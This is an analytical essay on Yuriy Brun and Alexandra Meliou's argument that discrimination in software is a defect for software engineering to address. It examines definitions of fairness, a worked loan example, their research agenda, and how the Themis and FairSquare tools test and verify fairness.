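# Yuriy Brun's argument that fairness is a software engineering responsibility

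## What does it mean to call discrimination a software defect?

A program that makes or informs decisions about people is fair, roughly, if it does not treat someone worse because of an attribute such as race or gender, though researchers disagree about how to make that precise. By 2018, machine learning researchers were designing algorithms meant to learn fair rules from biased records. In *Software Fairness* (2018), Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued that such algorithms could not be enough. They called discrimination a new kind of software defect and wrote that software engineering, the discipline of specifying, building, testing and maintaining programs, had yet to tackle it wholeheartedly.

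The six-page paper appeared in the new-ideas track of ESEC/FSE, a leading software engineering conference. It reports no new experiment. Its authors present it as a call to action and build on testing work they had published a year earlier. Brun later told UMass Amherst (2021) that the original idea of measuring bias in software was Meliou's.

Brun and Meliou open with examples of discrimination by software. Google Translate turned "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Turkish, which has one pronoun for both sexes, and then back into English with the nurse as a woman and the doctor as a man. YouTube's automatic captions were more accurate for men's voices than for women's. In 2013, Google searches for traditionally African American names were more likely to show advertisements for arrest records, though Google had fixed this by the time the paper appeared.

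### Two definitions and a third that resembles one of them

The standard example is a bank's loan program, which *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) calls LOAN. The program takes an applicant's income, savings, age, race and a few other details, and outputs yes or no. In the example, applicants are either green or purple, so that the arithmetic doesn't involve real groups.

Group fairness requires LOAN to approve each group at the same rate. If it approves 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green ones, its group score is the difference, 0.42. A fair program would score zero. Causal fairness requires LOAN to give the same answer when only the applicant's race changes. Race is the sensitive attribute here, the input that should not affect the decision. The causal score is the share of possible applications for which changing only the race changes the answer.

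A program can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose LOAN approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The group score is zero, yet LOAN can reject a purple applicant with large savings and accept a green one with an otherwise identical file. Suppose instead that LOAN approves everyone above a fixed income. Changing an applicant's race never changes the decision, so the program is causally fair, but if purple applicants at this bank earn less on average, fewer of them get loans. Brun and Meliou conclude that where race and income correlate, no program can satisfy both definitions except in some degenerate way, such as refusing everybody. That is slightly too strong, since a rule that relied only on something unrelated to race or income would also satisfy both, but the conclusion holds for any lender that wants to lend by income.

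The 2018 paper treats "individual" and "causal" fairness as two names for one idea, and this is a mistake worth correcting early. The first term belongs to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who meant something broader by it. They start from a function d(x, y) that measures how alike two people are for the task at hand, and they let the classifier M give each person a probability of each outcome. Fairness then requires, for every pair of people,

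D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. People who are alike for the purposes of credit must have nearly the same chance of credit. Dwork and colleagues wanted the function d to be public, and they imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

The difference matters when two applicants of different races live in different postcodes but pose the same credit risk. Causal fairness does not require that they be treated equally, because they differ in more than race, whereas Dwork's condition does if the distance function puts them at distance zero. Brun and Meliou list Dwork's definition separately in their review of related work, but they describe it as a rule that a "better" input must never miss out on the "better" output. The condition in Dwork's paper depends only on how similar two people are, not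 on which of them is better. Brun and Meliou also note that a domain expert must write the distance function, a requirement that Galhotra and colleagues had cited in 2017 as one their own approach avoids, to its advantage.

A program that never reads race cannot change its answer when race changes, so it is causally fair by construction, whatever it does with postcodes. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls the view that two people are similar when all their non-sensitive attributes match "fairness through unawareness", and judges it too permissive for this reason. The slides for *Engineering Software to Prevent Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, a January 2021 talk by Brun, Thomas and Meliou, list hiding the sensitive data as a candidate definition of fairness but call it "ineffective", because other inputs, known as proxies, correlate with the hidden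 data. Amazon's same-day delivery software, which in 2016 left out minority neighbourhoods without looking at race, would pass a causal test for race. The disparity shows up in the group rates among the people the company could actually serve, which Galhotra and colleagues measure separately and call apparent discrimination.

### The argument and its evidence

Brun and Meliou argue that software engineers should be involved because bias can come from ambiguous or incomplete requirements, poor design, coding errors, and unintended interactions between components, as well as from biased data. Better learning algorithms cannot remove all of these causes. They also compare fairness to security and maintainability, which engineers have learned they seldom achieve unless they attend to them from the first requirements onward. Fairness, they argue, likewise needs attention at every stage, from specification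 through design and testing to maintenance.

The list of causes is plausible, but most of the paper's evidence concerns only one of them, data. Translation, captioning, face recognition and the scoring of criminal defendants all involve behaviour that software learns from data. The paper's clearest example that needs no learned model is E-Verify, the system American employers use to check whether a new employee may work. It rejected naturalised citizens 30 times as often as natural-born ones, and legal nonimmigrants 50 times as often. The cause was still data, because the Department of Homeland Security's records contained more errors than those of the Social Security Administration.

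Brun and Meliou support the remaining causes with citations that are weaker than they look. They say discrimination can be an unintended product of self-organising systems, of interacting components or of conflicting changes by several developers, and they cite a dozen works that Brun co-wrote on adaptive systems, redundancy in distributed computing, private computation in the cloud and early warnings of conflicting edits. These are general papers about how complex software goes wrong, and none documents a program that discriminated for any of those reasons. Brun and Meliou also give no example of a discriminatory coding error.

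Later work has filled part of the gap. In *Software Engineering for Fairness*, Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues (2019) kept the data and the learning method fixed and changed only the hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer chooses before training. On a census dataset, tuning a logistic regression model cut the average gap in error rates between the sexes from 0.31 to 0.03. But recall, the share of actual high earners whom the model identified, fell from 0.42 to 0.04, a nearly total loss that the paper calls minor. Because the tuned model rarely predicted a high income for anyone, its favourable predictions could differ little between the sexes. The paper's table shows a more convincing result for race in the records of criminal defendants, where the gap fell from 0.25 to 0.15 with recall steady at 0.52 and slightly more false alarms, although the text reports no improvement on that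 dataset. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) also studied hyperparameters, looking for settings that systematically shift fairness across five common learning algorithms and six datasets.

So engineering choices matter even when the data don't change. But these choices are all within machine learning, and they are not evidence that mismatched components or merged edits produce discrimination. *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations* (2024) still ranks the input data as arguably the main source of bias, which training can amplify or suppress.

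Brun and Meliou could have reached their conclusion with a shorter argument. Even if all bias comes from data, an algorithm designed to remove it may fail. In their 2017 tests, when a decision-tree learner was constrained not to discriminate by gender, it discriminated much more by race. Someone therefore has to check the finished program, however good the learning method is in theory, and software engineers know how to do that.

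The analogy with security rests more on professional experience than on measurement. The paper cites a testing textbook and a research roadmap for adaptive systems to support the claim that such properties need attention throughout development. It cites examples of biased software to support the claim that neglecting fairness leads to bias. None of these sources compares projects that planned for fairness with similar projects that did not. The analogy is also imperfect, as the paper acknowledges when it discusses verification. One bad run, such as a crash, can prove that a program is incorrect, but many fairness properties, such as equal approval rates, can only be measured over many runs and depend on who the users are.

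### Defective by whose requirement?

A caption that gets a word wrong is incorrect no matter who is speaking. The other opening cases are less simple. The Turkish pronoun can refer to a man or a woman, so "She is a nurse" is a permissible translation, and there is no single correct advertisement to show beside a name. A requirement is a stated property that the finished software must have, and a fairness defect is behaviour that breaks a fairness requirement. If nobody has set such a requirement, there is no basis for calling the behaviour in these cases a defect.

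Galhotra and colleagues came close to saying this in 2017. They define discrimination as any causal influence of an input on an output, and they grant that it "is not necessarily bad", since software that sorts photographs of cats and dogs should discriminate between them. In their method, the stakeholder chooses which attributes to test. The loan example likewise depends on what the bank wants. A program that lends to everyone above a fixed income is sound if the bank has asked for causal fairness and defective if it has asked for group fairness, and inspecting the code can't settle which the bank should have asked for. Brun and Meliou accept that different definitions suit different contexts, and they include guidance for choosing among them in their list of research problems.

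Calling discrimination a defect lets engineers handle it as they handle other bugs, by reporting it, finding its cause and guarding against its return. The label is not evidence that a given disparity is wrong, so someone must first decide that on other grounds.

### Whose responsibility

Brun and Meliou assign responsibility for fairness to the software engineering research community. They say that the problems of producing fair software fall squarely in its domain, and they describe the machine learning work as complementary. They do not argue that individual programmers are morally to blame or legally liable for biased programs.

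Chakraborty and colleagues went further a year later, in a late-breaking-results poster at the ASE 2019 conference. They begin the abstract by asserting that software engineers have an ethical duty to strive to reduce software discrimination. They report that colleagues still sometimes asked whether engineers should or could solve this problem, and they give three answers. The first is that developers should make software conform to its required ethical standards. The second is that users will complain about unfair software whatever its makers think, and maintainers are responsible for repairing what users complain about. The third is that engineers already have a suitable tool, since they routinely tune hyperparameters for other purposes. Only the first answer is about ethics, and it assumes the duty instead of arguing for it. The second is the best of the three, but it is about what a maintainer's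 job includes and would apply equally to a slow-loading page. They cite Brun and Meliou for the proposal to make bias detection part of the software life cycle, which is in the 2018 paper, but they added the ethical duty themselves.

Brun's talks take the more modest position but state it more bluntly. The opening slides for the *FairWare 2018* workshop (Brun, Meliou and Johnson, 2018) list fairness among "systems problems" that run from specification to maintenance. In the abstract of his keynote *Causality and Fairness in Software*, Brun (2019) called even defining discrimination a complex task and divided the work among software engineering, machine learning, human-computer interaction and theoretical computer science. The 2021 talk presents the argument in a few slides. They start with "Design alone is not enough", then list four possible causes of bias, no longer including incomplete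 requirements, and then state that fairness is "just like quality and security", where the paper had said "analogous". Brun repeated the sequence in a later lecture, also titled *Software Fairness* (2023).

Both talks show the LOAN program beside the sentence "This talk is not about policy." Engineers, in this view, are responsible for checking whether the program meets the lender's obligations to its applicants, while others decide what those obligations are. But the 2021 slides also include policy as one of four fields in the research landscape, with machine learning, data and software engineering, and the FairWare slides list a connection with policy research as a goal.

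### Can the software be fair on its own?

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, deny that the labour divides so neatly. They criticise fairness research in machine learning, a field they work in themselves. Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, co-wrote the paper that Brun and Meliou cite for the conflict between fairness definitions. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice. A program is one part of such a system, so in their view calling it fair by itself is a category error, which they term an "abstraction error".

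Their main example is a tool that scores defendants before trial. The vendor guarantees that racial disparity will stay below some figure at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But the software outputs only a score, and what matters to the defendant is whether the result is release, bail or detention. The judge follows the score in some cases and not in others, so the judge effectively sets the thresholds, and the guarantee no longer describes what happens to defendants. If the judge departs from the score more often for one race than for another, the guarantee may be meaningless.

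The objection applies directly to the work behind the 2018 paper, because Galhotra and colleagues define software as a black box that maps inputs to an output. Selbst and colleagues trace this habit of thought to the first day of an introductory computing course. LOAN could score zero on both measures even if a loan officer overruled it only for purple applicants.

Brun and Meliou do not discuss this kind of case, but their paper suggests a reply. They claim that a program can break a fairness requirement, not that meeting one makes the bank fair. The biased score is still a fault even if a judge may ignore it, just as a faulty gauge is still a fault if the pilot may look out of the window. They also want engineers and clients to understand the context before choosing a definition, and they ask for analyses that reveal when meeting a requirement fails to achieve the goal behind it. A requirement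 could cover the judge's decisions as well as the tool's scores. Selbst and colleagues recommend studying the setting, including at least one social element in the model of the system, and stating which decision the fairness criterion applies to, and much of this could count as careful requirements work.

The reply leaves two questions unanswered. One is whether anyone should build the tool at all. That question comes first in Selbst and colleagues' process, but a life cycle that begins with eliciting requirements usually starts after it has been decided. The other is who sets the fairness requirement. Brun and Meliou mention engineers, clients and stakeholders. A defendant awaiting bail is not the client, and Selbst and colleagues observe that the people subject to such tools often have little voice in how others define fairness for them. The definition of fairness may also change through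 a court ruling or an election. When Brun and Meliou write about maintaining fairness, they mean preserving a chosen property while the code changes, which is a different task from noticing that the property is no longer the right one.

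## What did Brun and Meliou ask software engineering to do?

Brun and Meliou organize their research agenda by the stages of building software: requirements, design, testing and debugging, and verification. For each stage, they identify tasks that existing methods can't do. They address the agenda to researchers, who would have to invent most of the tools before working programmers could use them.

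### Requirements

Brun and Meliou ask for a catalogue of fairness definitions, with guidelines for when to use each. A bank ordering loan software can specify a response time that a tester can measure, but the tester cannot check whether the loans are fair until someone picks one of dozens of definitions. The guidelines would cover what engineers should ask a client, what each definition assumes, and how it would restrict the finished program. An early catalogue, Verma and Rubin's *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018), appeared the same year at the FairWare workshop, which Brun and Meliou helped to organise. Verma and Rubin applied twenty definitions to a single case study and showed that the same facts can count as fair or unfair depending on the definition.

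Brun and Meliou also want tools that warn when requirements conflict. Their example is the conflict between group fairness and causal fairness in a loan program. Suppose 100 green and 100 purple people apply to LOAN, and 20 of the green applicants and 80 of the purple ones have high incomes. If LOAN approves exactly the high earners, it approves 20% of green applicants and 80% of purple ones. Its group score is then 0.6, which is very poor, but it is causally fair.

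Now suppose that LOAN still looks only at income, but approves low earners with probability a and high earners with probability b. Since the program doesn't read race, a and b are the same for both groups. Equal approval rates then require

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.2a + 0.8b,

which gives 0.6a = 0.6b, and so a = b. The program has to ignore income altogether. The gap between the two rates is 0.6(b − a), so a looser requirement buys a little room. A bank that tolerates a gap of 12 percentage points can approve high earners 20 points more often than low earners.

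Brun and Meliou argue for the conflict differently, but their argument has a gap. They reason that if the approval rates are equal, some people in the poorer group must get loans while richer people in the other group do not, so the program is causally unfair. But those people differ in income as well as race, and causal fairness compares people who differ only in race. The impossibility claim also needs the premise that the program's decisions depend on an attribute correlated with race.

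Even that premise is not enough if the program may use a second such attribute. Suppose 60 of the low-income green applicants live in a district where no purple applicant lives, and LOAN approves anyone who has a high income or lives there. It approves 80 people from each group without using race as an input, so it satisfies both definitions while still considering income. Many people would object to this rule because the district is plainly a proxy for race. But the example shows that, besides the definitions, a tool for detecting conflicts must account for how attributes are distributed in each group and which ones the program may consider.

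A program can also meet a requirement while defeating its purpose. Brun and Meliou imagine a lender that approves all the tall applicants of one race, all the short applicants of the other, and nobody else. If half the applicants of each race are tall, a condition the paper leaves out, both races have an approval rate of 50% and the group score is zero. Checking height by itself doesn't reveal the bias either, because the lender approves half the tall applicants and half the short ones. The causal score would reveal it, because changing only an applicant's race reverses every decision, which gives the maximum score of 1.

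Someone who relies on group rates has to look at race and height together. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) gives the usual name for unfairness hidden in such combinations, "fairness gerrymandering", and notes that testing every possible subgroup scales badly. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide applicants into 1,024 subgroups, many with too few people to measure.

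Brun and Meliou want similar analyses to predict side effects, such as when a constraint on gender made a decision tree discriminate more by race.

### Can guidance settle which definition to use?

Beyond the arithmetic, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian trace the conflict between definitions to different beliefs about the world in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), which Brun and Meliou cite for the conflict. They separate the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability to repay, from what the decision-maker can observe, such as income. Someone who thinks the observations are accurate can be confident that treating people with similar records alike also treats people with similar abilities alike. Friedler and colleagues call this view "what you see is what you get", and they prove that without it nobody can guarantee that similar people are treated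 alike. The rival view, "we're all equal", holds that the groups have similar underlying abilities. On that view, the income gap between green and purple applicants misrepresents their abilities, and equal approval rates are a sensible target. Nobody can observe the underlying quality directly, so nobody can determine which view is right by testing the program.

Binns argues that the two kinds of measure don't express rival principles. They seem to conflict when people apply them without saying what unfairness they mean to correct. In his example, an employer adjusts a hiring model that favoured men, and a rejected man then points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. On Binns's account, whether he has a grievance depends on where the original disparity came from. A lender that decides by income alone still can't satisfy both definitions, but Binns's argument suggests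 that a useful guideline would have engineers ask the bank why it thinks green applicants earn less, and whether it regards that as a reason to lend to fewer of them. That would help more than a table prescribing one definition for loans.

The bank's answer may well be political. Narayanan (2018), in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, the tutorial Brun and Meliou cite for the number of fairness definitions, calls the definitions "laden with values and politics". Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, extend the objection to culture, arguing that evaluators use Western demographic categories and Western ideas of equity and harm, then present the result as universal. Evaluators also often use the majority group's results as the benchmark, so any departure from them looks like a deficiency.

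They object that most datasets come from Western settings and leave out oral traditions, Indigenous languages and communities that aren't online. They also object on ethical grounds to the use of low-paid workers in the Global South to label data, and to the environmental harm from large models, which falls hardest on people vulnerable to climate change. They want communities to help define fairness and design the tests, and people to have the right to refuse algorithmic decisions.

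The point about datasets is the hardest to answer, because a test suite with no speech in some dialect can't reveal that a captioning program fails on that dialect, whatever definition of fairness the tester has chosen. The complaints about labour and energy concern how companies build large models, and hardly apply to a short loan program that someone wrote by hand. On metrics, Brun and Meliou never claim that one definition suits everyone, and they propose guidelines because none does. Barcomb and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiment, so it doesn't measure how often another community would reject a system that satisfies a Western metric.

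Still, a catalogue helps only if it contains what people want to ask for. Barcomb and colleagues describe a conflict between a test that requires a model's behaviour to be fully transparent and a community that considers some of the knowledge involved its own and believes it should not be disclosed. An engineer can report that conflict but has no technical grounds for resolving it. The option to refuse an automated decision is even harder to include. A bank could require its software to offer every applicant a human decision instead, but a predictive policing tool affects a city's residents whether or not they consent, and the client is the city rather than the residents.

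A bank can use the kind of guidance Brun and Meliou propose to learn that lending by income alone will produce unequal approval rates, how unequal they will be, and what belief would justify accepting them. The bank must still decide for itself whether the income gap is an injustice that lending should offset.

### Design

Some requirements, such as security and ease of use, tend to conflict, and engineers often discover this only after building a prototype. Brun and Meliou expect fairness to conflict with other requirements too, and ask for tools that model a design and reveal the trade-offs earlier. They suggest borrowing methods already used for other trade-offs, including simulation and multi-objective optimisation, which looks for designs where no property can be improved without worsening another. For LOAN, such a tool could plot how much the bank favours high earners against the gap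 in approval rates, and the bank could then choose a point on the line.

Brun and Meliou also ask for design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems. Their model is the peer-to-peer network, which has no central machine whose failure would bring everything down. They offer no pattern for fairness, but two are easy to imagine. One would keep race away from the component that makes the decision. That secures causal fairness, but it hides sensitive data, which Brun called ineffective in his 2021 slides. Another would monitor approval rates and adjust the threshold for each race until the rates matched. That secures group fairness but violates causal fairness, because it uses race. These two patterns obviously conflict, and Brun and Meliou ask researchers to find out which patterns work together.

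### Testing and debugging

Engineers check software quality mainly by testing, and Brun and Meliou expect testing to be the main way to check fairness too. Ordinary test generators are unsuitable because they produce varied inputs to exercise more of the code, while a test of causal fairness needs two nearly identical inputs. A fairness tool must also calculate a score from many results instead of marking each test as a pass or a fail.

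By 2018 Themis could generate such tests for programs whose inputs are categories, like the fields of a loan application, where a tester can change an applicant's race by editing one field. Text and images are much harder. Testing a face recognition program for causal fairness requires two photographs that are identical except for the person's race. For language, the difficulty may be conceptual as well as technical. Brun and Meliou mention that language tools parse English written by white people more accurately than English written by people of other races. Rewriting a sentence in another dialect changes its words and grammar, and a parser is supposed to respond to both, so it isn't clear what the matching sentence would be.

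Brun and Meliou also ask for faster testing, since no one can try every combination of inputs in a real system. They suggest that a tool that has found one case of bias could search near it for others. Because fairness tests run a program repeatedly on similar inputs, the tool might also reuse some work from earlier runs.

Brun and Meliou want the same tests to catch fairness regressions, which are changes to code or data that introduce discrimination the software did not have before. A team that reruns its tests only when a programmer edits the code would miss a regression caused by retraining the model on new data.

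A test can show that a program discriminates, but not why. Brun and Meliou want debugging tools that trace the cause to the requirements, the algorithm, the code or the data. In their example, E-Verify, they blame database errors for rejection rates 30 times higher for naturalised citizens and 50 times higher for legal nonimmigrants.

The ratios compare false alarms that workers cleared up, not final rejections. When E-Verify can't match a worker's details to federal records, it issues a "tentative nonconfirmation", which the worker may contest. The source they cite, the United States Immigration Policy Program's *E-Verify* (2011), reports that in 2008, 0.1% of native-born citizens, 3.2% of foreign-born citizens and 5.3% of legal nonimmigrants, such as temporary workers, received one by mistake and then had it corrected. These errors were still a burden, and half of the interviewed workers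 who had corrected one had taken time off to do it. The figures also leave out people whose employers never told them about the problem.

Database errors were only part of the cause. The same report also cites misspelled names and names entered in the wrong order, both of which are more common with foreign names. According to the *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* from USCIS, the immigration agency that runs the system, the Social Security and Homeland Security systems also have no identifier in common. Many naturalisation records contain no Social Security number, and the form that new employees fill in doesn't ask citizens for their former immigration number. E-Verify could therefore fail to find someone's naturalisation record even if the record was accurate.

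This makes E-Verify better evidence for Brun and Meliou's argument than they realised. They lacked an example of bias caused by incomplete requirements and interacting components, and E-Verify provides one. Two databases had no reliable link, and a form left out a number that could have linked them, so correcting individual records would not have fixed the problem.

USCIS also notes that it doesn't consider these nonconfirmations errors, because E-Verify had accurately flagged a mismatch in the data. The software worked if the requirement was to flag mismatches, and was defective only if the requirement was to treat authorised workers alike wherever they were born.

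Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether anyone has fixed such a defect. The share of authorised workers who first received a nonconfirmation fell from 0.7% in 2005 to 0.3% in 2010. But in *Statement of Jessie Hahn*, congressional testimony for an advocacy group that opposes expanding E-Verify, Hahn (2025) says the evaluation behind these figures found little improvement for noncitizens. She adds that there is no current, externally reviewed figure.

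To find causes, Brun and Meliou propose adapting methods that infer causal relationships from data. Software is easier to study this way than most subjects because an engineer can run it again with one thing changed. A developer who suspected that name order was the problem could resubmit the same worker with the names reversed.

### Verification

Verification proves something about all of a program's behaviour, while testing only samples it. Brun and Meliou give three reasons why fairness is hard to verify. Many fairness properties are totals over many runs. They also depend on who uses the program, so a proof that covers every conceivable population may be impossible or irrelevant. And they often involve probabilities, which many verification methods can't handle. The first reason applies mainly to group fairness. If race must never change a decision, a single pair of applications is enough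 to show that a program violates that requirement.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, had already built a tool that handles all three difficulties for small programs. It takes the program that makes decisions, a second program that describes the population, and a fairness requirement stated in probabilities. In their introductory example, an employer hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus the college's rank come to more than −5. An applicant from the twelfth-ranked college thus needs more than seven years. The population program generates imaginary applicants whose colleges rank 25th on average, but it moves members of a minority five places down. The requirement is

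P(hired | minority) / P(hired | not minority) > 0.9.

Each possible applicant is a point in a three-dimensional space of ethnicity, college rank and experience. The applicants who belong to the majority and get hired fill a region of that space. Their probability is the region's volume, with each part weighted by how common such applicants are. This volume is hard to calculate exactly when the region has slanted boundaries, but the weighted volume of a box is easy to calculate. FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes that don't overlap, and their total weighted volume gives a lower bound on the probability. Boxes placed outside the region give an upper bound in the same way. The tool does this for each probability in the requirement and adds boxes until the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the requirement is met.

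The upper bound on the ratio fell below 0.9, which proved the hiring rule unfair even though it never reads ethnicity. When Albarghouthi and colleagues changed the rule to count each year of experience five times, the lower bound rose above 0.9 and the tool proved the new rule fair.

They then tested FairSquare on 13 small programs that predict who earns a high income, 11 learned from census data and two modified by hand. They paired each program with three models of the population and required women's rate of favourable predictions to be more than 85% of men's. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems within its time limits, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair. One decision tree was fair when the population model treated all attributes as independent, but unfair when the model let them correlate. A proof of fairness therefore applies to a program and a population model together, and is only as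 reliable as that model.

The two modified programs again show that definitions of fairness can conflict. Albarghouthi and colleagues altered one unfair decision tree so that it had a 15% chance of reversing an unfavourable decision about a woman. This made the tree fair under all three population models and lowered its accuracy only from 79% to 76%. But the tree never reverses a decision about a man with the same record, so the change that achieves group fairness violates causal fairness.

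FairSquare's main limitation is the size of the programs it can analyze. The largest neural network in the experiment had three inputs and two hidden units, and FairSquare couldn't determine whether it was fair under any of the population models. Albarghouthi and colleagues also explain how to express individual fairness by comparing two copies of the program run on similar people, but their experiments cover only group fairness. They say they take no position on which definition is right.

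Brun and Meliou ask for ways to turn more definitions of fairness into properties that a tool can prove. They also want programs to be able to check these properties while running, and tools to help developers remove any bias that a failed proof reveals.

### Maintenance

Brun and Meliou list four duties at the start of their paper, and maintaining fairness as software evolves is the only one without a subsection in the agenda. The paper instead suggests testing for regressions, which covers changes to code and data. FairSquare's results point to a harder case, in which the population changes but the software does not. If a bank opens branches in a new region, the mix of applicants changes, and a program that had equal approval rates may no longer have them, even though nobody has changed the code or retrained the model. A regression test that runs only when the software changes would not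 run in this case.

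## Can discrimination be tested for like other defects?

Testing was the only part of the agenda for which Brun and Meliou already had their own working tool. In 2017 they and Sainyam Galhotra released Themis, which runs a finished program on generated inputs and measures how much its decisions depend on attributes such as race. Themis is their main evidence that engineers can test for discrimination much as they test for other defects.

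### How Themis works

The user gives Themis a program, a schema listing the program's inputs and the values each can take, a margin of error and a confidence level. Galhotra and colleagues define both of their scores over K, the set of all inputs that the schema allows. Let S be the program and A the sensitive attributes under test. For each combination of values a that A can take, let p(a) be the share of inputs with those values that S approves. Then

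group score = max p(a) − min p(a),

causal score = the share of inputs k in K for which some k′ in K differs from k only in A, and S(k′) ≠ S(k).

Nobody can run a realistic program on every possible input, so Themis estimates the scores by sampling. To estimate LOAN's causal score for race, it draws a random application and runs LOAN on it. It then changes the race to each other value in turn, leaves the rest of the application alone, and runs LOAN again. As soon as one answer differs from the original, it counts the application and draws another. After r applications, p is the share it has counted, and the margin of error is

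z·sqrt(p(1 − p)/r),

where z depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. Themis stops when this falls below the margin the user chose. If race changes the answer for 11% of applications, a margin of five percentage points takes about 260 applications.

The formula is unreliable when p is near zero. Until Themis finds a first case of discrimination, p is 0 and so is the calculated error, however few applications it has tried. Themis therefore samples a minimum number of applications before it checks the formula. If that minimum were 100, a program that discriminated on 4.5% of applications would still have a 1% chance of showing no discrimination in the sample.

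In *Themis*, Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018) demonstrated a later version of the tool on a ten-line loan program. For green and orange applicants, the program approves incomes above $50,000. For other races, it approves everyone except those earning between $50,000 and $100,000. Race changes the decision in the bottom and middle income bands but not in the top one. If the three bands are equally likely, the causal score should be two-thirds, and Themis reported 66.9%. The group score for race should be zero, because the program approves two of the three bands for every race.

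Themis also lists the pairs it finds, such as an orange man in the middle band who gets a loan and an otherwise identical blue man who doesn't. A developer can run the program on both and see where it treats them differently, as with any other failing test.

Testers usually need a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. For loans, that would mean knowing who should get one. Themis needs no separate oracle for causal fairness because it only checks whether two answers match. But a program that refuses everybody passes this check, and so does one that makes equally bad decisions about every race. The check also assumes that a program always gives the same answer to the same input. If LOAN made some decisions at random, Themis could report chance differences as discrimination.

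### Searching for combinations of attributes

Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. LOAN has seven inputs, which form 127 possible sets. Themis starts with single attributes and moves on to larger sets. If race alone exceeds the threshold, Themis skips the 63 larger sets that include race, because none of them can score lower.

Adding age to a test for race can't lower the causal score, because a tester allowed to change both may still change only race. The group score can't fall either. If a tester divides the racial group with the highest approval rate by age, at least one part must have a rate at least as high as the whole group's. Likewise, at least one part of the group with the lowest rate must have a rate at least as low as that group's, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates can't shrink.

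With a threshold of 75%, skipping these sets cut the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for group discrimination and 148 for causal discrimination. A few programs dominate those averages. One needed 461 group tests instead of 6.1 million, while the reduction was less than a factor of three for four of the sixteen programs in the table. The geometric means, 151 and 26.4, better reflect the typical reduction.

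Themis also skips more tests when a program discriminates more. For one program, lowering the threshold from 70% to 60% reduced the search from 3,413 tests to 10, because Themis found a set over the threshold sooner. When a program discriminates very little, Themis can skip few sets, so confirming that software is fair takes more tests than finding that it is unfair.

### What the tests found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 instances of eight systems, each instance trained on a particular dataset with particular settings. Twelve came from four systems that researchers had designed to avoid discrimination, and the other eight came from four standard machine learning methods. Each instance predicted either whether someone in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 or whether someone in a German dataset had good credit. The credit data contained no information on race and combined gender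 with marital status. These were research programs, and Meliou told AIwire (2017) that nobody had used Themis on the software of banks or law enforcement.

The table gives some of the results for census data. "Constrained" means that the designers had tried to prevent discrimination by that attribute.

| Program | Race, group | Race, causal | Gender, group | Gender, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
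| Decision tree, constrained on gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Same method, constrained on race | 2.28% | 1.78% | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Naive Bayes, constrained on gender | 2.43% | 2.91% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Same method, constrained on race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.11% | 0.05% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

The first row is the paper's best evidence for measuring causal discrimination. The decision tree gave men and women favourable predictions at almost the same rate, yet changing only the gender reversed its prediction for 11.27% of inputs. The two scores imply that about 5.9% of inputs got the favourable prediction only as one gender and 5.4% only as the other, so the effects nearly cancelled out. The tree's designers had aimed for a form of group fairness and achieved it. The 11.27% is a defect only if someone required causal fairness.

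The same tree's racial scores are harder to interpret. In their 2021 slides, Brun and colleagues say that training the tree not to discriminate by gender "made it discriminate against race". But the experiment had no unconstrained version of that method, so the effect of the constraint can't be isolated. The ordinary decision tree scored close to zero on race, but it came from a different software library. Galhotra and colleagues also had to write their own version of the constrained method because they couldn't get the original code, although they checked that it matched the published results. Another fairness-aware decision tree, also constrained on gender, scored below 0.3% on both measures for gender and race.

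According to the paper's abstract, techniques for removing discrimination sometimes discriminate "against as much as 98% of an input subdomain". But in the results, the 98.1% score belongs to the ordinary decision tree, which was not designed to be fair, and it measures the effect of changing country and race together. The highest score for a fairness-aware program was 77.2%, for gender, marital status and race together.

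The 98.1% is also difficult to reconcile with the paper's other results. As race and country vary, the program's answers for one person's record form a grid, with a row for each of the five races in the census data and a column for each country. If the grid contains both answers, either some row contains both, so changing the country alone can reverse the decision, or each row has a single answer but the rows differ, so changing the race alone can always reverse it. Race alone almost never mattered to this program, so nearly every mixed grid must have at least one mixed row out of five, and country alone should have scored at least 19%. The paper lists the sensitive attributes that scored 5% or more, and country is not on the list for this program. The experiment's sampling error of five percentage points is too small to explain the difference.

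### Possible applicants and actual applicants

Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score can never exceed the causal score. If K contains every possible application, each green application can be paired with a purple one that is identical except for race. If LOAN approves 65% of the purple applications and 23% of the green ones, it must give the two applications different answers in at least 42% of the pairs. The causal score can be higher, because it also counts any pairs in which LOAN approves only the green application, and those pairs lower the group score.

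Several entries in the results seem to break this rule. For example, a logistic regression program constrained on race had a group score of 8.90% for gender and a causal score of 7.20%. The theorem applies to exact scores, but Themis estimates each score from a sample. The group estimate also combines errors from two approval rates, so it can be off by more than the margin for either. A second experiment in the same paper put the constrained decision tree's causal score for race at 36.6% instead of 38.40%. Errors of that size could explain a difference of one or two points between programs, but not the large results.

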